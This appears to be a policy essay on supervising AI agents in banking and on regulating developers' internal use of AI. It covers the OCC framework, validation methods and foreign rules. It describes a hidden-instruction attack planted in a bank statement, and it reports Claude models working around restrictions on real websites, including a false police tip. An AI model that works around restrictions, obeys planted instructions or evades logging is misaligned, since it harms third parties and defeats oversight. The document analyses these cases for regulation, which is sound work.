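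Under the framework, examiners should consider the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely humans oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

This suits agents better than a statement of purpose because, before deployment, the bank can write down which files an agent may open, which actions it may take, who may give it work and when a human must step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank might use to rate the risk, including whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. A bank could call a scorer being tested on 200 applicants immaterial under SR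 26-2, but an examiner using the new framework has a clearer reason to ask what happens to those people.

The framework separates two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. The choice depends partly on volume. If the officer has five hours to approve the agent's work on 300 applications, each gets

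300 minutes ÷ 300 applications = 1 minute,

which is enough to glance at a recommendation but not to read a file. The bank could have the officer examine only the refusals and a random sample of the rest, or give the agent fewer files.

The OCC's framework is not binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster still recommends it as a guide to what examiners may ask. The OCC issued the framework alone, whereas it issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

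### Validating the agent

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to the agent, but a bank could try the same steps to validate it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. The OCC is more cautious. According to Morrison Foerster, it says in its framework that some principles of model risk management may be "instructive" if banks adapt them.

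To assess a model's conceptual soundness, a validator normally examines its design, assumptions and data. The developer of a closed language model won't show the bank its parameters or training data, and even with both, the validator couldn't trace a loan refusal to a particular assumption. For conventional models, the agencies already accept that comparing a model with others or measuring what drives its output may be more practical than studying its theory. The validator can do both with the agent, by comparing its ranking with the old scorer's and by submitting the same loan file twice with only the applicant's name or postcode changed.

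The validator can also examine everything around the model, such as the bank's instructions and connected tools, and the documents the agent can read. Unlike a credit scorer, which takes in numbers, an agent reads text, so an applicant could hide an instruction to recommend approval in a bank statement. Testing for hidden instructions is more useful than asking the agent to explain its ranking, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

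**Outcomes analysis.** Back-testing needs a prediction and a result, and parts of the agent's work have both. If the validator makes the agent state each applicant's chance of default, the bank can compare those figures with actual defaults, as it would for a scorer. The bank can also check figures that the agent copies from payslips against the payslips themselves.

A memo about an applicant has no single correct version, so the bank could ask several experienced officers to grade a sample of memos without telling them whether a colleague or the agent wrote each one. SR 26-2 recommends quantitative checks on the results when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, and the agent's judgement plays a similar role to the expert's. But the officers may all miss the same problems, and a well-written memo can earn a better grade than it deserves.

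An agent may also give different answers to the same question. Suppose the validator submits one file 20 times and the agent recommends approval 16 times. If that reflects its true rate, the chance that two identical applicants would get different recommendations is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent.

An ordinary scoring model gives identical applicants the same score, so giving them different scores is a new kind of unfairness. Repeating the test on borderline files would reveal it, but comparing scores with later defaults would not.

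Rare errors are harder to rule out. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 test files without a serious mistake, such as mixing up two applicants. If its true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so the bank can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below that. An error rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean nearly one serious mistake a day at 300 applications a day. The bank would need about 30,000 clean tests, on files that resemble its real ones, to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

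The bank's tests apply only to the version it tested. The model's developer may replace that version a month later, perhaps with a better one that behaves differently on loan files. The bank can ask for advance notice or pay to stay on the old version for a while. To monitor for changes, it can also keep a fixed set of old loan files and run them through the model after every update.

The comparison has to allow for the agent's ordinary inconsistency. If the agent changes its recommendation on 5 per cent of 500 files when nobody has altered anything, the bank should expect about 25 changes between two runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 5. If 40 recommendations change after an update, the update probably affected the agent's judgement, and the validator should check which applicants did worse. The overall approval rate can hide this, because the new version might approve the same number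 of people but choose different ones.

Models bought from vendors are harder for a bank to validate than its own. The office agent has at least two suppliers, the software company and the developer of the language model, and the bank may have a contract only with the first. A bank can negotiate for test results and warnings of changes, but the developer may have thousands of business customers and little reason to adapt to one of them.

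The bank also needs a plan in case the model becomes unavailable. SR 26-2 dropped the older advice to plan for losing a vendor, but the OCC's framework brings back something like it, with fallback processes and continuity arrangements. For the loan department, the fallback could be the old scorer and a few employees who still know how to use it.

Bankers who favour required processes can fairly say that all of this is still validation. The validator can't certify the agent for every task, but can test it on the work the bank gives it and confirm that the limits hold. If the software lets the agent draft letters but not send them, the bank can test that restriction properly without seeing inside the model. Limits on access do much less to stop a loan officer from relying on a mistaken memo the agent wrote.

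### How Britain, Canada and Singapore treat generative AI

The American exclusion was not the only option. British, Canadian and Singaporean regulators have all written texts that can apply to generative AI:

| Text | Does it cover generative AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | No, the agencies exclude it by name | Issued April 2026 |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Yes, through a broad definition of a model | Took effect May 2024 |
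| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Yes, through a definition that includes AI methods | Takes effect May 2027 |
| Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk | Yes, by name, along with agents | Proposed November 2025 |

SS1/23 comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so a language model that writes credit memos can fall within it, although SS1/23 doesn't mention generative AI.

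Canada's guideline has a wider reach because the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions wrote it for all the institutions it regulates, including insurers. Its definition of a model includes machine learning, with no exception for systems that generate text. The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed guidelines on AI as a whole, which would apply to every kind of financial institution in proportion to how it uses AI.

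British and American validators face the same difficulty when they can't see inside a language model. The two countries differ in what they expect of a bank before validation. A British bank that treats its office agent as a model should list it, give it an owner and rate its risk, so someone has to ask what it does with loan files. An American bank may well do the same under its own policies, or because it expects an examiner to ask, but it would not depart from SR 26-2 by skipping these steps.

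A broad definition also doesn't address every worry about agents. Validating a bank's own agent does not stop someone else's agent from breaking in. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure.

### When the developer is the only user

Some harm occurs before a bank or any other customer is involved. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for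 all its internal evaluations.

A rule on uses barely applies to the false tip, because no customer had put the model to any use. The law enforcement entry in Annex III covers tools for the police, not software that writes to them. Bank guidance doesn't apply either. That leaves rules on developers, which legislators wrote mainly for released models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how these rules treat systems that a developer uses only within its own organisation. Such systems can be riskier than products built from the same model. Developers often use versions that will comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers never see these systems, so nobody outside the company is likely to report a problem.

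Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably applies to most internal use. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use", and the exemption for research and testing covers only what happens before that point. A separate exemption for scientific research is narrow, and shouldn't protect a company that uses AI to speed up work on its next commercial model. For general-purpose models, they rely on the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service.

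But they also expect the EU's AI Office to learn little about internal systems. It would see the developer's general safety framework, but the detailed report on each model is due only when the model goes on the market. These two points are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system counts as putting it on the market, the detailed report should be due then as well. The AI Office could settle this by saying which reading it accepts.

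California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments, normally every quarter. It must review them before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, so it is unclear whether use by 50 engineers for a year or by 5,000 for a week would count.

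Internal systems can also change faster than these reports are filed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. Each change is too minor to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, but by March the system may be far more capable. The state later receives a quarterly summary without the underlying test data, so it cannot independently check the summary.

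A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without violating the ban.

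None of these rules would clearly have made Anthropic report the false tip. SB 53's critical safety incidents involve death, injury, catastrophic harm or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model is also probably below California's compute threshold, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the EU's definition of a serious incident requires much graver harm than the tip caused. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but they would have needed a different law to insist on a faster warning.

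Perault could reply that one false tip in a spam folder is poor evidence for a new law, and that existing law already covers real damage. That is fair for the tip but less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in, where models still under test broke into another company. Laws against false reports and hacking also generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and in these cases no person meant to file a false report or hack anyone.

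The case for rules on developers is strongest here, because only the developer can control a model at this stage. SB 53 already requires a plan for internal risks, and an inspector could check a control such as Anthropic's suspension of internet access. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. They suggest that duties could begin when a system does work the company relies on or gains access to sensitive infrastructure, whether or not the company calls it research. Regulators would find these conditions hard to verify from outside. A limit based on how much computation the system uses while running would be easier to check, but might be a poor measure of the danger. Either approach would need technically competent inspectors and protection for trade secrets.

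A narrower duty would have covered the false tip. Legislators could require developers to report any unauthorised action by their models on someone else's computer system, however small the damage. The developer wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or decide whether its use of the model was extensive, and the website's owner could get a warning within days. The developer would still have to find the action in its logs. A model that works around one restriction may also evade the logging.
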